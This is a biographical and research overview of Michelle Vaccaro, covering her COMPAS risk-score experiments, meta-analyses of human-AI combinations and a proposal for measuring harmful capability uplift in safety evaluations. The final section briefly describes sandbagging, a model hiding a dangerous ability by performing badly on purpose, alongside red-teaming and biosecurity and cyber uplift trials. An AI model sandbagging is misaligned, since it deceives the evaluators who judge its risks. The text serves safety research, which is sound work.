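# Michelle Vaccaro: career and research on how people and AI systems work together

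## Her career, and the Harvard experiments on algorithmic advice

Michelle Vaccaro is a researcher who studies how people work with artificial intelligence (AI) and, more recently, how AI systems deal with one another. Much of her work concerns human-AI combinations, in which one or more people and an AI system work on the same task, usually with the AI advising and the person deciding. For example, a doctor might read a scan alongside a program's diagnosis, or a judge might see a computed risk score before setting bail. Institutions that adopt such arrangements expect the pair to do better than the person alone, and perhaps better than the machine alone, and Vaccaro's studies test that expectation.

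### Career

Vaccaro studied computer science at Harvard College and graduated summa cum laude in 2019, with highest departmental honours. Her bachelor's thesis won the Thomas T. Hoopes Prize, according to the speaker biography in MIT Media Lab's *AHA Seminar Series* (2026). She then worked at Goldman Sachs in foreign exchange strategy and structuring. According to an MIT profile, she began a doctorate at the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society (IDSS) in September 2021, with support from the Bose and Accenture fellowships.

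Vaccaro's doctoral programme was in MIT's IDSS, but *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) gives her affiliation as the MIT Sloan School of Management, the university's business school. Thomas Malone and Abdullah Almaatouq, her co-authors on a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations, belong to Sloan, which houses Malone's Center for Collective Intelligence.

Her dissertation is titled "Interaction with AI Systems". MIT IDSS's *SES Dissertation Defense* (2026) lists the defence for 14 May 2026, with a committee of Malone, Almaatouq, Sinan Aral and Dean Eckles. Three of the five chapters deal with people and AI. Chapter 1 is the meta-analysis, which statistically pools 106 earlier experiments. Chapter 2 is an experiment on how expert and AI forecasts shape the public's expectations of emerging technologies and decisions about them, but the defence notice does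 not include its results. Chapter 3 proposes a way to measure how far AI can help people cause harm.

The last two chapters are about AI agents, which are language models that receive instructions and then act on their own. Chapter 4 reports on a negotiation competition between agents. Chapter 5 argues that researchers who experiment on agents should preregister their work by publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data.

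Vaccaro received her doctorate from MIT in spring 2026. *Honoring the graduates of 2026* (2026) lists her among the doctoral recipients of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, and *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), an MIT Sloan press release of 8 June, describes her as an MIT PhD graduate. As of May 2026, she was an incoming assistant professor at Harvard Business School.

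### A risk score as a test case

This line of work began with her bachelor's thesis on COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Many American state courts use scores of this kind when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. By 2019 researchers had argued at length about whether COMPAS was accurate and whether it was fair to black defendants. Vaccaro (2019), in *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making*, pointed out that in this debate researchers had treated the software as the decision-maker. In court, a judge uses the score as advice and makes the decision, so the important question is how the score affects that decision.

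Chess offered some reason to hope that the pair would do well. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov helped set up a 2005 tournament in which people played alongside chess programs, and the mixed teams beat both solo humans and solo computers. The usual explanation was that people were better at long-term strategy and programs were better at calculating millions of positions.

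For criminal risk, however, a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that online workers who read short descriptions of defendants predicted reoffending about as accurately and fairly as the COMPAS software. But Dressel and Farid tested people and software separately, so none of the workers saw a COMPAS score when making their predictions.

The thesis combined the two in a pair of experiments. Vaccaro and Jim Waldo, a Harvard computer scientist, published them in *The effects of mixing machine learning and human judgement* (2019). The paper presents the experiments in the opposite order from the thesis, and the numbering below follows the paper.

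### Experiment one: people with and without the score

Vaccaro and Waldo recruited 225 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned 75 to each of three conditions. Everyone assessed the same 40 defendants, who were real people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had gathered their records for its own analysis of risk scores. From the 7,214 entries, the researchers kept only black and white defendants, to match earlier studies, and removed cannabis charges because people in the pilot had objected that cannabis was legal. They then drew the 40 profiles at random.

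Each profile was a short paragraph giving the defendant's race, sex, age, charge, and adult and juvenile record. After reading it, participants rated the defendant's risk and predicted whether they would commit another crime within two years. The control group saw only the profile. A second group also saw the defendant's COMPAS score. A third saw the profile, the score and a written warning that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The warning was modelled on language from the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis*.

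| Who predicts | Correct | Against people alone | Against COMPAS alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 54.2% | | −10.8 points |
| People with the score | 51.0% | −3.2 points | −14.0 points |
| People with the score and the warning | 53.5% | −0.7 points | −11.5 points |
| COMPAS alone | 65.0% | +10.8 points | |

Vaccaro's later work uses the term *human augmentation* when a human and an AI together perform better than the human alone, and *human-AI synergy* when they perform better than either one alone. Here, augmentation would have required a result above 54.2%, and synergy a result above 65.0%. Neither group that saw the score achieved even augmentation.

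The drop in accuracy from 54.2% to 51.0% has a p-value of 0.146, meaning that if the score had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in seven. That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −7.5 to +1 percentage points for the effect of showing the score. The experiment therefore cannot settle whether the score harmed accuracy, but it comes close to ruling out a useful gain, at least for these participants and these 40 defendants. The result might have been different with another 40 defendants, and the interval does not account for this because it is based only on variation between participants.

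Workers earned $1, plus $2 if their accuracy exceeded 65%, which gave them a reason to try but perhaps less reason to copy COMPAS. If the 65.0% accuracy reported for COMPAS refers to the same 40 profiles, the software got 26 right. A worker who always followed it would have scored exactly 65% and missed the bonus, though participants could not have known this.

Vaccaro and Waldo suggest that COMPAS's advice failed to help, despite its better record, because people and COMPAS are too much alike. They argue that combinations work when the partners have different strengths, and that Dressel and Farid had shown that people and COMPAS perform at a similar level. This explanation fits their own data badly, because COMPAS beat their unaided participants by 10.8 points, a difference they call significant. They also describe people with the score as only "slightly" worse than COMPAS alone, and not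 significantly so, although the gap is 14 points. If 10.8 points is a significant difference, 14 points between groups of the same size almost certainly is too. The sentence may be a slip, since the description would fit the comparison between people with the score and people without it, where the gap is 3.2 points and not significant.

The argument has a further weakness that better numbers would not fix. Two people can each be right about 26 of 40 defendants but wrong about quite different ones, in which case each could help correct the other's mistakes. Finding out whether people and COMPAS could complement each other therefore requires comparing their errors defendant by defendant, because overall accuracy does not show where their errors differ.

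A simpler explanation is that the participants had little to add. Their accuracy was 54.2%, only slightly better than a coin toss. To beat COMPAS, they had to overrule it when it was wrong, but they couldn't tell when that was from the one-paragraph profiles, and they had no other information about the defendants. They could have matched it by always deferring to it, but they didn't. When asked afterwards how they had used the scores, some said they ignored them and some said they relied on them heavily, while others said they used them as a starting point or to check their own view.

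The written warning made no significant difference to accuracy (53.5% against 51.0%, p = 0.149), and no participant mentioned it when explaining how they had used the scores. Vaccaro and Waldo take this as evidence that the kind of advisement the Wisconsin court required may do little, since people tend to skim disclaimers. But accuracy is an odd measure of the warning's effect, because the warning was about race. It could have worked by changing which defendants people rated as dangerous without changing the number of correct answers.

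Vaccaro's thesis reports findings on race that are missing from the published paper. Participants who saw COMPAS scores produced more favourable outcomes for white defendants relative to black defendants. The shift appeared on two measures of fairness: balanced error rates, which compare how often each group suffers each kind of mistake, and accuracy equity, which compares how accurate the predictions are for each group. The warning did not significantly change the fairness of the predictions. The thesis shows that the scores did influence people in experiment one, even though average accuracy stayed roughly the same and showed no significant effect.

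### Experiment two: moving the score

The second experiment measured that influence directly by changing the scores. It drew on research on anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate toward a number they saw beforehand. In the classic 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who spun 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who spun 65 guessed 45%.

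Psychologists measure the strength of the pull with an *anchoring index*, which is the difference between the two groups' average estimates divided by the difference between the anchors they saw. For the wheel, this is 20 divided by 55, or about 36%. An index of 0% means people ignored the anchor, and 100% means their estimates moved as far as the anchor did.

Vaccaro and Waldo used the same 40 defendants and rate of pay, with two new groups of participants. One group saw every COMPAS score lowered by 3 points, to a minimum of 0, and the other saw every score raised by 3 points, to a maximum of 10. For a defendant whose real score was 5, the first group saw a 2 and the second saw an 8, so the anchors were 6 points apart. If the first group rated him 3.3 on average and the second 6.7, the anchoring index would be the difference of 3.4 divided by 6, or about 57%.

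That is close to the reported result. Averaged over the 40 defendants, the index was 56.71%. Rating the same people with the same records, the low-score group gave an average of 3.88 (95% confidence interval 3.39 to 4.36) and the high-score group 5.96 (5.36 to 6.56). A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001).

The paper reports that the low group's ratings were "42.3% lower" than the high group's. The 2.08-point difference is 42.3% of 4.92, the midpoint between the two averages. A percentage drop is usually measured from the higher figure, and by that measure the drop is 35%.

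The index is harder to reconcile with the averages. A difference of 2.08 points is only 35% of a 6-point gap between anchors, not 57%. The limits at 0 and 10 narrowed the gap for some defendants. Someone with a real score of 10, for example, appeared as a 7 or a 10, only 3 points apart. But for 2.08 points to be 56.71% of the average gap, the anchors would have to be about 3.7 points apart on average, and only defendants with real scores of 1, 9 or 10 had gaps of 4 points or less. The paper averaged the index one defendant at a time, which can shift the result somewhat, but only an unusual pattern of answers would explain the whole discrepancy. A safer estimate is that participants moved between a third and a little over half as far as the score did, which is a large effect even at the low end.

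The participants' shift toward the scores may have been a sensible use of advice rather than a bias, as Vaccaro and Waldo call it. Unlike the number from the rigged wheel, which carried no information about the United Nations, a COMPAS score does carry information about a defendant, and the participants had no way of knowing that someone had altered the scores. A person who is right 54% of the time should move toward an estimate from a system that is right 65% of the time, and arguably further than these participants did. To separate bias from sensible use of advice, the experiment would have needed another group that saw numbers it knew to be random.

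Courts often defend risk scores on the ground that a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the output and makes the final decision, will catch the software's mistakes. Here the scores were wrong by 3 points for most defendants, always in the same direction, and participants' judgments shifted a good part of the way with them. Whether this came from bias or from reasonable trust, participants did not correct the error. Vaccaro also found that they could only sometimes tell when the scores had influenced them.

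The score did not improve accuracy in one experiment but changed ratings substantially in the other. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different outcomes. Accuracy was based on a yes-or-no prediction, and a rating can move from 4 to 5 without changing a no to a yes. Where predictions did change, some would have gone from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

### From online workers to judges

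No judges took part in either experiment, so Vaccaro and Waldo draw on earlier studies of anchoring in experts to argue that their findings apply more widely. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents visit a house, read a booklet that gave either a low or a high asking price, and estimate the house's value. The agents' anchoring index was 41%, compared with 48% for business students with no experience of property. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had judges throw loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. The judges proposed an average of five months after a low roll and eight after a high one. Vaccaro and Waldo reason that if professionals are about as easy to anchor as beginners, judges and parole officers will respond to risk scores much as the online workers did.

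That is a good argument for expecting *some* effect, but a weaker one for expecting an effect of the same size. The workers had one paragraph to weigh against the score, whereas a judge has a case file, two lawyers and often the defendant in the room. The workers also answered with a risk rating, the same kind of number as the anchor, which made it easy to move their answers toward it. A judge has to turn a score into a bail condition or a prison term, and weighs things the score does not measure, such as the seriousness of the crime. The accuracy results apply even less well to judges, because the workers were barely better than chance and judges may be better or worse than that.

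Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later studied felony sentencing in Virginia courts after the state introduced risk scores. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter sentences to low-scoring ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Part of the reason was that the scores marked young defendants as high risk, while judges continued to treat youth as grounds for leniency.

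In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which a judge saw in some cases and not in others. In the early data, seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. Like experiment one, the trial compared having a score with not having one, and both could miss an effect if harsher decisions for some defendants cancelled out milder ones for others. The Virginia study is better evidence that scores influence real judges, although there too the scores carried real information, so following them was not necessarily a mistake. Neither study altered the scores, so neither repeats experiment two. Repeating it with judges would mean giving them scores that the researchers knew to be wrong, which a court could hardly allow with real defendants. Mock case files would be the nearest substitute.

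## The 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations

The COMPAS experiments tested one risk score on 40 defendants. Finding out whether people and computers usually do better together requires comparing many experiments using a common measure. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022), which Vaccaro co-wrote with first author Andres Campero, proposed one. The measure divides the average performance of the person and computer together by the average of whichever did better alone. A ratio of 1.2 means the pair did 20% better than the better partner alone, and a ratio below 1 means the pair did worse.

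Campero and colleagues calculated the ratio for 79 results from 25 recent papers, and the highest was 1.36. The supplement to a later version, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, reports that the average was 0.96 and that 38% of results were above 1. The team also surveyed 49 researchers who had published such studies. Their median guesses were that half the experiments would show an improvement and that the average ratio would be 1.2.

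In another experiment, people rebuilt web pages with help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Programmers worked 27% faster with it. Fifty people who could not program did about as well with GPT-3 as the programmers, although neither they nor GPT-3 could have done the job alone.

The ratio is awkward to use with percentages. Improvements from 50% to 55% correct and from 90% to 99% both give 1.1, yet the second removes nine-tenths of the errors. When the team submitted the work to the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*, a reviewer advised them to play down the ratio, cut the GPT-3 experiment and expand the survey of earlier studies. They did all three, according to the reports and replies in the journal's *Peer Review Information* (2024). The same reviewer suggested the word "augmentation" for what the draft called "weak synergy", reasoning that a person also does better with Google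 or Word, and nobody would call that synergy.

### How the study worked

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched three academic databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes (measured differences in performance). Vaccaro's COMPAS experiments were published in 2019, too early to be included.

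To be included, a study had to report how well the human and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. All three results are needed to distinguish augmentation from synergy. This rule excluded much of the early research on generative AI, which often left out the AI-alone result. It also excluded tasks that neither partner can do alone, so the case of non-programmers building web pages with GPT-3, perhaps the clearest example of synergy in the 2022 paper, would not have qualified.

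The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, errors and quality, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, a difference between two averages measured in standard deviations:

g = J × (average together − average of the baseline) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. For augmentation, the baseline is the human alone, and for synergy it is whichever of the human or the AI did better on average. Suppose people score 60 alone, the AI scores 75, the combination scores 70, and s is 10. Before the correction, augmentation is +1.0 and synergy is −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

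Choosing the better of the human and the AI from the same data used to test for synergy makes synergy slightly harder to find. When the two are nearly equal, the one that scores higher in an experiment often does so by chance, and the combination then has to beat that inflated score.

One experiment could supply several effect sizes. A team might compare three versions of an AI display with a single group working unaided. If that group happened to do badly, all three displays would look good, and treating them as three independent findings would count the same luck three times. Vaccaro and her co-authors therefore used a three-level model:

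g<sub>ij</sub> = μ + u<sub>j</sub> + v<sub>ij</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Each effect size in the model is the sum of the overall average, a deviation shared by all effects from the same experiment, a deviation specific to that effect, and sampling error. A further adjustment to the standard errors corrected for groups of participants that appeared in more than one comparison. Clustering by paper instead of by experiment barely changed the averages, and no single effect, experiment or paper accounted for them.

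### Better than people, worse than the better partner

| Results included | Effect sizes | Synergy (95% interval) | Augmentation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
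| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |
| AI explained its output | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) |

On average, people did clearly better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended most on which partner was better alone. The combination beat both when the human was better, but fell well short of the AI when the AI was better.

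People gained from the AI's help whether they or the AI performed better alone, and they gained more where the AI was better (0.74 against 0.40). Synergy was negative in those cases because the combination was compared with the AI alone, which was harder to beat. The overall synergy figure of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was better alone in 67% of the results. A rough calculation from the two subgroup averages suggests that overall synergy would have been zero if that share had been about 46%.

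Decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number, showed a loss. Creation tasks, with open-ended output such as text or images, showed a gain, but it was not significantly above zero. The difference between the two was significant (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

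Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In one, an AI classified the images it was more confident about and passed the rest to a person. Together they got 84% right, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for the person alone. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were worse than the summaries people wrote unaided. The average effect across the three experiments was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

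Explanations of the AI's output and displays of its confidence made no significant difference to synergy or augmentation. Many researchers had been working on these features. Vaccaro and colleagues proposed that the field give them less attention and instead study task type, relative ability and the division of labour.

### Fake reviews and birds

Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate the effect of relative ability with two tasks from one study by Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong. Both tasks had the same interface, source of participants and AI accuracy.

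| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has misidentified one, but someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has no basis for overruling the AI.

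Some arithmetic supports this reading. If the human's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, and a perfect referee always picked the right answer when either had it, the pair would be right about 88% of the time on reviews and 95% on birds. Both tasks left room to improve on the better partner, but people used much of it only with the birds. The COMPAS participants, who did little better than chance unaided, also fit the pattern. But the review and bird tasks differ in more ways than human skill, and the example comes from the same studies that produced the pattern, so it illustrates the hypothesis without testing it. A test would train some people on a task, leave others untrained, and compare how well each group judged when to overrule the AI.

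### What the averages leave out

The I² statistic for synergy is 97.7%, meaning that nearly all the variation between results comes from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The average effect is −0.23, and the estimated standard deviation of those real differences is about 1.1, so a system one standard deviation below the average would show a very large loss (−1.3) and one the same distance above it a large gain (+0.9). A particular hospital or company can therefore infer little about its own likely results from the average.

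In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, so the study is mostly about people taking advice from machines. Other arrangements may work better. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because the two made different mistakes.

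The augmentation figure may be too high. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, possibly because small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. The researchers found no such pattern for synergy. They argue that any publication bias would have favoured positive results, so it is unlikely to explain the negative average.

A peer reviewer raised a different objection, pointing out that hospitals and courts keep a person involved mainly to catch rare, serious errors, which average accuracy hides. If an AI is right 99% of the time and a person prevents the one error in a thousand that would kill a patient, the combination could be worth having even if it scored lower overall. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by how serious they are.

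People may not catch such errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were shown wrong readings of mammograms that they believed came from an AI. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy also fell. The value of a human check has to be shown for each system, and the experiments in the meta-analysis mostly did not measure it.

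The data also predate today's models. The search ended in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and most of the experiments used older, non-generative AI. For 65 of the 370 results, the experimenters simulated the AI's output instead of using a working system.

Synergy rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, although *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that the studies from 2022–23 show no overall effect. But augmentation hardly changed between 2020 and 2022 (0.64 to 0.58), while performance relative to the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that the later experiments tended to use AI systems that were weaker relative to their tasks, so the rise in synergy is poor evidence that people had learned to work with AI.

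### The public reception

In October 2024, MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) announced that human-AI combinations often did worse on decisions than the best of humans or AI alone. MIT Media Lab lists coverage in Forbes, Psychology Today, Yahoo! Finance and Charter. The designer Josh Clark drew a lesson for human oversight under the heading "Poor Performers Make Poor Supervisors". His *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (2024) included the important condition that the loss occurs where people are worse than the AI to begin with.

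*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, goes further and describes collaboration in some domains as "a consistent failure". But in 140 of 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone. Compared with the AI alone, the average effect was +0.30 in the combination's favour, though not significantly different from zero (−0.03 to 0.62). The negative headline figure comes from comparing each combination with whichever partner did better alone, which an organisation may not know in advance.

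Vaccaro and colleagues wrote that they did not think their result meant "combining humans and AI is a bad idea". Where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, the relevant question is whether AI improves that person's decisions, and on average it did. Malone also said companies would be wrong to conclude that they should pause their efforts at human-AI collaboration.

Vaccaro publicly advised measuring how well human-AI systems work, which makes sense given how widely the results vary. "Many organizations may be overestimating the effectiveness of their current systems," she said in the MIT Sloan release. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, she recommended starting with a simple workflow, then monitoring and refining it. The article also suggests randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and both together.

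In the same article, she said the team had found that humans excel at subtasks involving context and emotional intelligence, and AI at repetitive, high-volume ones. That goes beyond the data, because the meta-analysis did not measure performance by subtask, and only 4 of its 370 effect sizes came from experiments that assigned subtasks in advance.

### Reanalysis and a larger update

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) made the most direct challenge in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They went back to all 74 papers and recorded what participants had a chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Without that feedback, people can hardly discover when the AI is reliable, which is the skill the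 hotel and bird example depends on.

Feedback mattered most when the AI also gave explanations. In those cases, synergy was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without feedback and +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with it, although the second interval includes zero. This would help explain why explanations seemed useless in the original analysis, which averaged the two situations together. The evidence is thin, since only 24 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback, and no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Berger and colleagues say such experiments are needed. Still, their result is a good reason to continue research on explanations, which Vaccaro and her colleagues had come close to advising against in 2024.

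Medical research has found a similar gap between augmentation and synergy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues pooled 52 health-care studies and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a trial in which GPT-4 did not improve physicians' performance. Physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

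In October 2026 the original three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published *AutoAnalysis*, a much larger analysis limited to generative AI. They used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers, and the system repeats the process as new studies appear. The published analysis covered 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, with almost no overlap with the earlier set.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
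|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

The same pattern appears in new studies of a different kind of AI, which supports it more strongly than anything in the 2024 paper. The synergy estimate is lower than before, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that synergy has declined. A decline would not be surprising, because AI will be the better partner on more tasks as it improves, and combinations fell short on such tasks in the 2024 paper. The reviewer who raised the issue of rare errors had predicted this.

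Dividing the work between human and AI was associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031), which fits the earlier hint from three experiments. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation this time (p = 0.002). The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for new experiments.

Fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, so the synergy estimate is based on 54 experiments. Outside one publisher's library, the AI agents compiling the data looked for open-access copies of papers, so they may have missed work behind paywalls. An auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong figures in 30 papers. But both models could miss the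 same errors, and the researchers did the human checks themselves, on a small scale. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to run and publish, so the AI systems that participants worked with were generally older than the ones that compiled the results.

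## Measuring how much AI helps people cause harm

Both of Vaccaro's meta-analyses found that people do better on average with AI than without it. This could help a doctor read a scan, but it could also help someone plan an attack. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro and her MIT colleagues Jaeyoon Song, Almaatouq and Michiel Bakker argue that developers should measure what they call *harmful capability uplift* before releasing a model. This is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm when using an AI model rather than conventional tools such as search engines. The paper is her most direct statement on AI safety. It proposes a method but does not report a new experiment.

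### What existing safety tests leave out

Developers commonly test new models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or prompts. Benchmarks are quick and easy to repeat, but scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a developer can present gains in capability as progress on safety. A model may also hide a dangerous ability by performing badly on purpose, which is called "sandbagging".

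Developers also ask people to rate a model's answers. Google, for example, had specialists judge how accurately its models answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These raters judge the answers without trying to use them. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, is closer to real misuse, but it usually ends once the model produces that output. The testers don't learn whether a user could have acted on it or found the same thing with a web search.

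Without that comparison, a test can overstate or understate how much a model helps people cause harm. A model that repeats a dangerous fact from a library book fails the red-team exercise but adds little to what anyone can already do. Another model might avoid every forbidden sentence and still help a patient user get past many small obstacles.

### Three conditions and two ratios

Like the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis, the proposed experiment tests people alone, AI alone and the two together. The people without AI still have ordinary tools such as web search. The AI-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to specify in advance the factors that might increase uplift, such as practice with the model, extra software tools or more computing time, and to vary them where possible.

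Two ratios summarise the results, where H is the average score of people alone, AI the score of the model alone, and HAI the score of people with the model:

U = HAI / H

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

U measures uplift, and S is the synergy ratio from the 2022 performance test. Suppose people score 20 alone, the model scores 50, and people with the model score 40. Then U is 2 (40/20) and S is 0.8 (40/50). The model doubled people's scores, even though they would have scored higher by copying its answers. A low S in a safety test is therefore not reassuring. If these users learned to defer to the model completely, U would rise to 2.5.

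A recent trial shows a similar pattern. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and coding problems relevant to biosecurity, with either internet access alone or internet access plus several leading 2025 models. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure, that novices with AI were "4.16×" more accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success rather than the success rates. The ratio of the success rates, U, is about 3.4. On most of the benchmarks that compared the two, models working alone did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49 out of 100 and novices with AI scored 25, so S was about 0.5.

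### What a ratio conceals

The same trial shows why U can be a poor measure of danger. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the trial's tasks.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | U | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 5.1 | 27.7 | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| Coding subtask | 16.7 | 77.8 | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| Pathogen questions | 10.4 | 41.3 | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| Long virology problem | 58.2 | 53.4 | 0.9 | −4.8 |

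The virology questions have the highest ratio, but novices with AI scored under 28. On the coding subtask, novices went from mostly failing without AI to mostly succeeding with it, yet the ratio is lower. A regulator who set the limit at U = 5 would flag the virology result but not the coding result.

Vaccaro and colleagues say the ratio makes results comparable across measures, including subjective quality scores. That holds only if a score of zero means no ability. A rise from 1 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 gives U = 2. If the same scale were numbered from 1 to 11, the same improvement would be a rise from 2 to 3, giving U = 1.5.

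When H is 0, the ratio becomes infinite. The paper treats this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny, because the model has enabled people to do something they could not do before. But H is estimated from a sample, so it can be 0 even if some people could do the task unaided. If one person in 20 could, a control group of eight would have no successes about two times in three. A single success in the AI group would then make U infinite. If nobody succeeds in either group, U is 0/0, which is undefined.

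That last case is realistic. In a trial with 157 people for the UK's AI Security Institute, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*) found that almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. They reported gains in percentage points, which can be calculated even when a group scores zero. On the easiest challenge, completion was 18 points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technically trained participants, though the study's estimates were generally not statistically significant.

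The position paper recommends that developers publish all three scores alongside the ratios. This is a partial remedy, because anyone can then calculate the gain in points.

### How large an effect to look for

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks, most of them by AI companies. Five supplied ratios, which ranged from 0.94 to 2.5. Four gave no sample size, some of the others had only eight or ten people per condition, and only one released its data. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet yields a ratio of 2.1, but a later Anthropic report yields 1.5 for the same model on the same kind of task.

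The paper recommends that researchers worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. It calls for at least 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists. Behavioural studies often use 80%. But with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, 95% power only makes the two errors equally likely. A study would need even higher power, or a looser limit on false alarms, to make missed dangers less likely than false alarms.

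The paper also says that a finding of "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety. Researchers who want to call a model safe should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

All of this depends on the effect size researchers choose. The paper's example is U = 5, twice the largest ratio in its own table, which is 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that uplift trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to place that model under stricter safeguards, so a company has already acted at a level well below U = 5. Detecting a smaller effect requires a much larger study. If 5% of people succeed unaided, a trial needs roughly 75 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, but roughly 360 for a 2.5-fold increase.

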